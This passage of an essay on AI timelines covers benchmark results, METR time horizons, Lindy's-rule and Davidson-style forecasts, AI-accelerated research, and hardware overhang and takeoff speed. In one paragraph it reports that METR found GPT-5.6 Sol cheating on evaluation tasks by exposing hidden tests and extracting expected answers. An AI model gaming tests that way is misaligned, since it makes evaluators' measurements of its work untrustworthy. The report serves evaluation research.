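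Some very narrow systems also do well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC puzzles. Training and answering took a little over four hours on one graphics chip, and its score on the public puzzles was about the same as o3's earlier score on a private set. In Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a program with no neural network solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. Both results show that clever design can replace a lot of scale on a narrow task. But neither program could do a person's job, so a high ARC score is evidence of general ability only if the system was not designed specifically for the puzzles.

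The games show signs of the same problem. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on one Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

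The sceptics' case also has a weakness, because a harder test has followed every success. Chollet's foundation has a fair defence, since it set out to measure whatever gap remained between AI and people, and said when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation. But if sceptics name the essential ability they think is missing only after models have passed the latest test, no result could count against their view.

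The foundation made one testable prediction, which turned out to be wrong. It expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it could finish. With OpenAI's context settings, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

### Learning from experience

Hassabis and Sutton both find that present systems lack continual learning, and the available measurements of it cover only short periods. One comes from test-time training, in which a program trains a network a little further on a puzzle's examples, usually with variations such as rotated grids, before the network answers. Test-time training reached 53.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles in 2024. The following year, a team from Nvidia used it, along with artificial practice puzzles, to win the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 24%. So changing a network's parameters while it is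 in use can work, at least for one puzzle at a time.

OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol measured a different kind of learning, in which the model's parameters stay fixed and it improves by keeping a better record. Neither result shows how well an AI would learn over six months in a job. A direct test would compare an AI that had done the job for six months with a fresh copy that had only its written notes. If both did equally well, and much better than a beginner, good notes would be enough. If neither did much better than a beginner, that would be strong evidence for Hassabis's view that a technique is missing.

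ARC-AGI-3 is the best recent measure of learning from few examples, and Astra's result on it is impressive. Astra learned the rules of small unfamiliar worlds from less experience than ordinary people needed. It also wrote itself compact notes on objects, rules and plans in a kind of algebra. Supporters of world models and supporters of symbols can both claim these notes as what they had been asking for. However, the score measures efficiency only by the number of actions, so it leaves out expense. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried.

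The physical world still looks much harder. Transformer notes that its reporter needed 50 supervised hours at the wheel to qualify for a licence in Florida, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have driven over 130,000 times as far. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because it did not need every mile for training, its cars have to be much safer than a new driver, and the reporter had already spent a whole childhood learning how things move. But if Waymo needed even 1% of those miles, it still needed more than a thousand times as many as the reporter.

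### Reliable work on long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures long tasks by how much time they take people. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, sees which ones a model completes, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is 40 hours, or one working week, and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of ten-hour tasks but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. Such a model is still far from reliable enough to be left alone for a week.

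METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays press reports that the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, meaning the length of task they can do, is about one working week and doubles every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year, which is also how fast Genewein and colleagues think effective compute is growing. If both figures are right, the horizon is rising in proportion to effective compute, with no sign of a plateau. But both are rough, and Faisal adds that models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement.

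The measurement has also become less reliable in other ways. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task it put code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) used only five tasks, including a cut-down contest in training a small language model and an exercise in judging conceptual arguments.

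METR's tasks must also be ones that a computer or an examiner can mark clearly, and real work is often messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the length of real research tasks its models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is a serious objection to those forecasts, but the length of these tasks was still growing.

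GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 2 November 2026, gives a bleaker picture. It covers realistic work in 11 fields and allows up to eight hours for each task. In finance, for example, the model has to find what it needs among thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%, and every model scored zero in law. These figures probably understate the models' abilities. Safety filters blocked some of the work, and the tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so benefit when models appear to need more of it. Even so, a model that could do nearly all of a capable person's intellectual work would not score zero in law.

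Consistency is a separate problem from length. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI says a model released on 17 November answered 62.5% of a set of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must lie between 62.5%, if it always gets the same questions right and the rest wrong, and 91%, if it is equally likely to get any question wrong. An employer could work around the first kind of failure by learning which questions not to give the model, but the second kind is worse because any answer might be wrong.

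### What would count against each view

Brockman and Marcus agree that the same model can be superhuman at one task and fail at a basic one. According to R&D World, Brockman expects performance on the models' weakest tasks to keep improving, while Marcus thinks the failures are structural. Results since 2024 mostly support Brockman, because scores have risen quickly on the tests that sceptics chose as barriers. But many of those scores rose after a change of method, and most of the tests measure short tasks with clear answers.

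The compute view would be less plausible if an ability that most people have, measured with private tasks, barely improved while effective compute grew a thousandfold and other scores kept rising. The zeros in law on GDPx are a possible example. They would be much stronger evidence if they lasted through several generations of models trained on plenty of legal text and good feedback, because otherwise the models might only lack training data. The evidence would be stronger still if a new method then solved the problem with a small fraction of the compute.

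If a transformer trained and run by the methods of 2026 spent a year in an unfamiliar job and improved as much as a good new employee, that would be strong evidence against the view that an idea is missing. Learning to drive from 50 hours of practice would be nearly as strong. But neither result would settle anything unless both sides had said beforehand which methods count as existing ones. They did not do this in 2023 for reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, so both can now cite o3 in support of their view.

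All the systems in these tests ran on conventional processors, so each success makes it harder to argue that human-level AI needs another kind of machine. Evidence for such a need would be an ability that many different programs failed to achieve on conventional processors but that another kind of device had.

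## How to forecast when a step may be missing

Human-level AI could need a new paradigm and still arrive soon. Many people argue that needing one puts it far off, but that conclusion also requires an estimate of how long the paradigm will take to arrive. DeepMind's researchers consider paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict. If they are right, we can't rule out one happening next year.

### A rule for waiting times

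In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander estimates the wait for a new paradigm using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Transformers appeared nine years ago, so he expects another advance of that size in about nine more years. The same rule gives about sixteen years for an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

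The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose the last big advance came T years ago, and today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between that advance and the next. If a fraction f of the gap has passed, the whole gap is T/f years long. The wait from now will exceed t years only if T/f is greater than T + t, which means that f is less than T/(T + t). Since f is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of still waiting after t years is:

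T/(T + t)

| Chance that the advance has come | Years from now, T = 9 | Years from now, T = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 9 | 16 |
| 75% | 27 | 48 |

Alexander concludes that even someone who is sure a new paradigm is missing should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. He adds that people who think LLMs are enough expect human-level AI in about the same time. This comparison makes his case look slightly stronger than it is, because it compares an early date for the new paradigm with a typical date for LLMs. If the missing paradigm moves the median from four years to nine, that is still a real delay. But he is right that a 25% chance within a few years is too large to dismiss as "far off".

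### Which advances count

The forecast depends on the choice of T. Alexander's list of landmarks begins with neural networks in the 1950s and the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers, in 1967. It continues with deep learning, the transformer, the training on human feedback that made chatbots possible (2022) and long chains of reasoning (2024). If the missing step is about as big as chains of reasoning, T is 2 and the rule gives even odds of finding it within two years. If it is as basic as the multi-layer perceptron, T is 59 and the rule gives only a 25% chance of finding it within about twenty years.

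Sceptics disagree about how far back AI research went wrong. By Alexander's account, LeCun thinks the first human-level AI may still use deep learning, which suggests the missing step is comparable to the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which sounds more like a step on the scale of deep learning. Alexander's list also leaves out backpropagation, and people often recognise a landmark only years later. If the missing idea has already been published, we can infer little from the time since 2017 about when somebody will notice it.

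The rule has a mixed record on Alexander's own list. In 1975, eight years after the multi-layer perceptron, its median estimate for the next landmark would have been around 1983. That landmark, deep learning, came in 2010, and the rule gave only a 19% chance of a wait that long. In 2016, six years after deep learning, the rule gave a 14% chance of another landmark within a year, and the transformer arrived in 2017. The rule's range is so wide that neither miss refutes it, but its median is too uncertain to use as a predicted date.

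Alexander thinks that as a field runs out of easy ideas, it usually gains enough researchers to compensate. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, so he expects the true wait to be shorter than the Lindy rule implies and calls its estimate a useful upper bound. "Upper bound" is too strong, because his list contains a gap of 43 years and, even under the rule, there is a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next advance comparable to the transformer.

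### Would a new paradigm start where LLMs stop?

Alexander also argues that a missing paradigm might cause almost no delay. While LLMs keep improving with scale, laboratories have little reason to gamble on other approaches. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have. Progress would then resume from where LLMs left off, at about the same rate. The best way to forecast would therefore be to extrapolate LLM progress, even if LLMs themselves never reach human level.

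Reasoning models fit this account fairly well, because they grew out of a prompting trick that researchers already had. But the argument assumes that one of the existing proposals will work. Neural network research stalled for years more than once between 1967 and 2010. The assumption also fits poorly with Lindy's rule, which gives even odds that the next idea as important as the transformer is at least nine years away.

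A new method might also perform much worse than the old one at first. If its advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, a laboratory that compares a small, untuned version with its own best LLM could easily reject the right method.

Alexander is more convincing about what happens after somebody recognises the idea. He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. Companies now own enough chips to train a very large model as soon as they have a method they trust.

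### Allowing for both possibilities

A forecaster who is unsure whether a step is missing can estimate the chance of human-level AI with and without a missing step, then average the two estimates, weighting each by how likely that case is. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose that if no step is missing, human-level AI has a median arrival time of four years, with the same chance of arriving in each year that remains. The chance that it has arrived within t years is then:

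1 − 2^(−t/4)

If a step is missing, suppose that the wait for it follows Lindy's rule with T = 9, and that developers then need two years to apply it. After the first two years, the chance of arrival within t years is:

(t − 2)/(t + 7)

| Probability that no step is missing | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58% | 82% | 4 years |
| 50% | 41% | 65% | 6.4 years |
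| 20% | 32% | 54% | 8.8 years |
| 0% | 25% | 47% | 11 years |

On these assumptions, someone who thinks it 80% likely that LLMs lack something essential should still put the chance of human-level AI within ten years slightly above even. Someone who forecasts four years from the trend alone, ignoring the possibility of a missing step, would overstate the five-year chance by 17 percentage points if there is really an even chance that a step is missing.

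The results also depend on the other guesses. If developers need five years instead of two to apply the new idea, the chances at even odds fall to 29% within five years and 59% within ten. If they need two years but T = 16, the chances are 37% and 58%.

The longer human-level AI takes to arrive, the more likely it is that a step is missing. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds, and believes that four years without human-level AI has a 50% chance of happening if no step is missing and an 82% chance if one is. If those four years pass without it, the forecaster should raise the probability of a missing step to about 62%, which favours the sceptics but doesn't settle the question.

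### More than one missing step

Hassabis has spoken of one or two more breakthroughs, and the difference matters a great deal. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each breakthrough is equally likely to come in any year that remains, with an average wait of nine years. The chance of one breakthrough within t years is 1 − e^(−t/9), or 67% within ten years. If the search for a second can begin only when the first is complete, the chance of having both within t years is:

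1 − e^(−t/9) × (1 + t/9)

The chance of making two breakthroughs in sequence within ten years is just over 30%, and for three it is about 10%. If researchers can look for two at the same time, the chance of finding both within ten years is 45%. A forecast therefore depends on whether the breakthroughs must come in sequence, as well as on how many are needed. Better memory and better planning might be separate projects, but nobody can tune a training method for an architecture that doesn't exist yet.

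This calculation will overestimate the wait if you split one problem into many steps and give each the waiting time of a major discovery. Smaller steps should have shorter waits. Five additions to LLMs that average a year each will take five years on average even if they come one after another, which is less than the average wait for a single breakthrough in the example. DeepMind's "evolutions" are more like these additions than like a breakthrough such as the transformer.

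### Starting from years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimates the chance of AGI while assuming almost nothing about how it would work. He treats each year of AI research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success. A forecaster starts with a guess, called the first-trial probability, and lowers the estimate a little after each failure.

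In the simplest version, with a first-trial probability p and n failures so far, the chance of still having no AGI after t more years is:

(m + n)/(m + n + t), where m = 1/p − 1

This is Lindy's formula with m imaginary years of failure added to the real ones. Seventy years passed from 1956, when a summer workshop gave the field its name, to the end of 2025. If p is 1 in 300, m is 299 and the chance of AGI in the following ten years is 2.6%. With no imaginary failures, the chance would be 12.5%.

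Both figures are far below Alexander's because they measure the wait from the start of the field, while he measures it from the latest big advance. His method counts the progress since 1956 and assumes that one more step would be enough. The simplest version of Davidson's method gives the same forecast for a field one step from its goal as for a field ten steps away, since both have the same record of failure.

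Davidson (2021), in *Report on semi-informative priors*, also tried counting trials by researcher-years or by the compute used to develop AI. Both have grown quickly, so this method puts many more trials in recent and future years than in the 1960s, which raises the estimated chance of AGI soon. He also considered versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, and others in which it may be impossible. His central estimate for the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, with plausible inputs giving 1% to 18%. For 2100, it was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

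*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide from Epoch AI, explains a method that starts with a probability that AI research would succeed on its first trial. This probability expresses how sceptical a forecaster was at the outset, and forecasters can vary it to see how much it matters. A commenter on the guide called the method useless, arguing that AI research had no clear first trial and that a probability for that trial should not govern all the later ones. The objection is fair if someone takes the first trial literally. A more serious limitation is that the method deliberately ignores what AI can now do. It is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only how long people have been trying to build human-level AI, but anyone who has used a 2026 model also knows something about current capabilities.

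### Extrapolating from what AI already does

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relies almost entirely on the information that Davidson left out. Its main programming milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI system so capable that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used three trends to estimate when AI will reach this milestone: METR's time horizons, the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

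Their simple model of uplift shows how the method works. If uplift is now u₀, and the part above 1 doubles every d months, then uplift after t months is:

u = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that d, the time the part of uplift above 1 takes to double, was five months. He put the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of around May 2028. Present uplift might be as low as 1.04, his rough lower bound, which would make the date about 23 months later. Doubling d to ten months would make it about 21 months later.

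The three trends gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak support, because he guessed the inputs for all three himself, and all three would be wrong if present methods stopped improving before they produced an Automated Coder.

The model has no term for an idea that nobody has had, so its developers adjust the results to allow for unknown obstacles. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, lengthens his forecast to cover mistakes in the model and shortages of data. An earlier model predicted a slightly stronger milestone for December 2028, but Lifland put it at 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to the truth. Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly because of unknown obstacles. His reduction amounts to a one-in-seven chance that, if the model predicts arrival by that date,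 something outside the model will prevent it.

One in seven seems low for someone who takes the missing-idea view seriously, though an Automated Coder may need fewer new ideas than human-level AI. They could still use the model in place of the illustration's exponential, as the part of the mixture that assumes no step is missing, and give the other part a larger weight.

### Forecasts in late 2026

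In November 2026 the group moved its dates much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Human-level AI is less demanding, so it would come no later. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%.

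The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Counting only 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a pace about 1.7 times the old one, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

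The result is important but uncertain. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The old rate of progress may also have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and the index consists of tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely on METR's judgement.

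The AI Futures Project's own model had predicted this poorly. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulations that matched the new figure, which moved the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher to February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues say they are still unsure what went wrong. When a model has just made such a large error, it makes sense to trust its dates less as well as to move them.

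Other forecasters are more cautious, even when they share the general outlook. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an August 2025 study in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of past predictions) estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

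| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2021 | AGI | 8% by 2036 |
| Superforecasters | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 8% by 2029 |
| Experts in the same study | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 20% by 2029 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI able to build its successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Below 50% in 2027 |
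| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

These forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. An AI could do excellent machine-learning research and still be a poor lawyer. The later forecasters had also seen far more capable systems than Davidson had in 2021.

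Individual forecasts have moved a lot as well. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025, then moved to 2028 a month later and to the end of 2029 by August, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His median for the Automated Coder then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If a few months of news can move a median by a year or more, the median is uncertain by at least that much, even if the forecaster was right to revise it.

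The gap Naam found between METR's chart and real work is also evidence against the early dates, and he cites data from both Google and OpenAI. METR's assessment and Naam's data could both be right, because models can improve quickly on well-defined tests while the work around those tests stays difficult for them. If a missing step concerns that surrounding work, an index of well-defined tasks might not reveal it.

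### Could AI find the missing idea?

If AI makes the search for a new paradigm s times as fast, the wait should be shorter, and Lindy's rule gives T/(T + st) as the chance of still waiting after t years. With T = 9 and s = 1.7, the median wait falls from nine years to 5.3, and the time to reach a 25% chance of a new paradigm falls from three years to less than two. But METR's figure of 1.7 describes how fast test scores rise at one company, and the search for a new idea may not have sped up by the same amount.

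The laboratories' own figures mostly show how much their staff use AI and how productive they feel. Researchers at Anthropic reported in an April 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. In informal polls in October, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them around twelve times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds the work valuable, but it doesn't show whether any of it led to a new idea.

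One of Anthropic's measures comes closer to the question. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company compared Claude with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Choosing well among possible next steps is part of what researchers call taste, and it helps a scientist waste fewer experiments, but inventing something like the transformer takes much more.

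Outside tests have had mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Chenglei Si and two co-authors in which reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's. In another study, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra gave AI four research projects to attempt by itself and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. A good-looking proposal is easy to produce, but researchers have to run the experiment to find out whether the idea is good.

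People still direct most of the work inside Anthropic. According to a statement by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028.

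Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much AI would have to help research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. In their calibration, multiplying the efficiency of algorithms by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those 6.5 points must then multiply research productivity by at least 2.7, or about 15% per point.

They estimate the actual gain from two Claude models released about fifteen months and 16 points apart. If productivity rose fourfold over that period, the gain was about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. At that rate, 6.5 points multiply productivity by about 1.75. The feedback was therefore real but too weak to sustain itself, and the fourfold figure was probably an overestimate. But 9% is an average over the period, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues published in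 September, before METR's assessment.

AI might speed up some research a great deal without finding a new paradigm. It helps most where it can check results with little compute, as when it makes an existing program run faster. Testing a new architecture takes far more compute, and the CES model shows how a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back AI researchers as it does human ones. Suppose two necessary parts of a training method each use half the compute. If AI makes one part a hundred times as efficient and leaves the other alone, total compute falls only from 100 units to 50.5. Rapid progress would then stop until somebody improved the other part.

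Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes a similar limit for a whole paradigm. He compares g, the amount by which an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, with σ, the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify one another while g/σ is above 1. In his example, progress runs from x = 0 today to x = 1, the limit of the current paradigm, and

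σ = 2/(1 − x)

If g stays at 5, the ratio starts at 2.5 and falls to 1 when x reaches 0.6. If human-level AI lies at 0.5, the feedback is still strengthening progress when AI reaches that level. If it lies at 0.7, the amplification ends before then, although slower progress can continue. If it lies beyond 1, reaching it requires a new paradigm. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody knows where human-level AI lies on such a scale. The example shows that a year or two of faster progress would not rule out a missing step later.

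Narrow research could still lead to a broad discovery. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI trying only to raise its scores might come across a method that learns from few examples and keeps updating the model's parameters during use. That is close to what Hassabis thinks is missing, and a lab that already had the chips could try it immediately. None of the productivity figures from Anthropic or OpenAI shows that an AI has found such a method.

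## How sudden the arrival would be under each view

In 2010 Shulman and Sandberg argued that the timing of human-level AI is connected to how much warning people would get and how many such systems would be running a month later. They expected the takeoff, meaning the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, to be fairly gradual if human-level AI comes early and abrupt if it comes late.

### Why a late arrival would be abrupt

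Sandberg gives the reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer*. In steps:

1. More computing power makes an AI more effective, because it can think faster, think better or run in more copies.
2. If hardware is the limit, somebody will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. The AI then takes up nearly the whole machine, and its makers can add copies only as fast as they get more hardware.
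3. If an idea is the limit, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the idea. By the time they find it, computers are much more powerful than a human-level AI needs, so the makers can immediately run many copies or very fast ones.

The spare computing power in step 3 is a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines this as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time the software is ready. Without an overhang, the first system is very expensive and such systems remain rare.

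The size of the overhang depends on L, the number of years between having good enough hardware and having the software. If computing power doubles every d years, then:

overhang = 2^(L/d)

If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a wait of three years gives a fourfold overhang, fifteen years gives about a thousandfold, and thirty years gives about a millionfold. If there is no wait, there is no overhang, and the makers need fifteen years to go from one copy to a thousand.

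Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff, but there are at least two ways to do it. Thought might need so much computation that powerful enough hardware also arrives late, or hardware might stop improving soon after it matches the brain, so a delay would add no computing power. The first is less plausible than it was in 2010, because large data centres now match or exceed most estimates of the brain's computing power.

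Sandberg expected software progress to be slow because important discoveries seem to come one after another. Between 1970 and 2010, hardware improved about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science grew twentyfold, but AI did not improve nearly as much. He also thought the necessary insights were rare. *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* makes the related criticism that current models of automated AI research neglect the limits on how much research can be done in parallel.

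This explanation for slow software also weakens the case for an abrupt takeoff. If far more human researchers could not speed up the discoveries, a million copies of an AI researcher might not speed them up much either. Faster thinking could help more than extra copies, and Salamon and Bostrom's *The Intelligence Explosion* lists speed first among its reasons for expecting a rapid transition. But if a project takes nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for experiments, thinking a hundred times as fast shortens it only from twelve months to a little over three. An overhang could therefore suddenly increase how much work AI does without increasing its intelligence as suddenly.

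If human-level AI needs a new kind of machine, the number of AIs can grow only as fast as factories produce those machines. Brain emulations, by contrast, might run on ordinary chips, so if scanning or neuroscience held them up, they would arrive with an overhang of chips already available to run them. Enhanced researchers would take decades to grow up, but any algorithm they found for conventional chips could run on all the chips that existed by then.

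### Counting the copies

Suppose a company finds the missing idea when it has 200,000 chips, each able to do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Together the chips can do about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing that by an estimate of the brain's operations per second gives the number of human-speed minds the chips could run. Without needing sleep, each mind could work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week.

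| Operations per second for one mind | Copies | Equivalent number of full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2,000,000 | 8.4 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 200,000 | 840,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2,000 | 8,400 |

Chips usually spend much of their time waiting for data, which would make these figures too high. At 30% of full speed, the middle figure falls to 60,000 copies.

Memory could be a tighter limit. If each chip has 0.288 terabytes of memory, the cluster has 57,600 terabytes. A mind that stores one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses needs 100 terabytes, so the cluster can hold only 576 separate minds, however fast its chips are. If Byrnes is right that 100 gigabytes is enough, the cluster can hold 576,000.

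Copies that use the same parameters can share one stored set, as many users of an LLM do now. Sharing would be harder if each copy learned by changing its own parameters, so continual learning, which Hassabis thinks is missing, might make the overhang smaller.

Memory bandwidth mainly limits how fast an AI can run. A chip that reads 8 terabytes a second can read 0.288 terabytes of memory about 28 times a second. If an AI that filled that memory had to use all its parameters more often than that, the chip would be too slow, even with arithmetic capacity to spare. So it may be easier to use spare computing power to run more copies than to run faster ones.

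A similar calculation undermines the prediction that the start would be gradual if hardware is the limit. Sandberg assumed that the first human-level AI would barely fit on its makers' computer, but training a neural network takes far more compute than running it. If a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP lasts 100 days, the chips are doing about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The same chips could then run about 58,000 minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, subject to the same limits on memory and bandwidth. So even if hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI would probably arrive as a large workforce.

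That workforce might then improve its own software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, without more chips. The two main obstacles it identifies are the compute needed for experiments and the months it can take to train each new model. If AI can get around these, an early arrival could be abrupt too.

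In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that such growth would last, because research tends to yield less as the easy discoveries run out. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He also cites a 1960 model of accelerating population growth in which the world's population became infinite by 2026. These are good reasons to doubt that AI would keep accelerating until it was thousands of times more intelligent than people, but weaker reasons to doubt a sudden start, since tens of thousands of copies could begin work at once even if the software never improved again.

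### Modern chess programs on old computers

Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, measured the overhang in chess by working out how slow a computer could be and still play as well as Garry Kasparov when running a modern program (*Measuring hardware overhang*, 2020). IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat Kasparov in 1997, when he was world champion.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of:

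1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An advantage of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850.

Hippke used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs that did not rely on a neural network. He ran 10,000 matches among Stockfish 8, slower versions of it and a series of older programs. He imitated slower computers by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could examine, then used old speed tests to match each limit to a number of MIPS and a year.

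The chess program Stockfish's rating fell from about 3,400 on a modern machine to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS (million instructions per second). A 486 desktop computer from 1994 could run at 70 MIPS. So ordinary computers were fast enough to match the champion three years before Deep Blue beat him, but nobody had the right program. Hippke estimated the largest overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

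The experiment probably makes the overhang look larger than it was. Hippke kept memory constant, although a real 1994 computer might have had too little. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also pointed out in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that programmers had used large computers to produce some of the knowledge in modern programs. Programmers in 1994 could perhaps have run Stockfish 8 without being able to develop it in practice.

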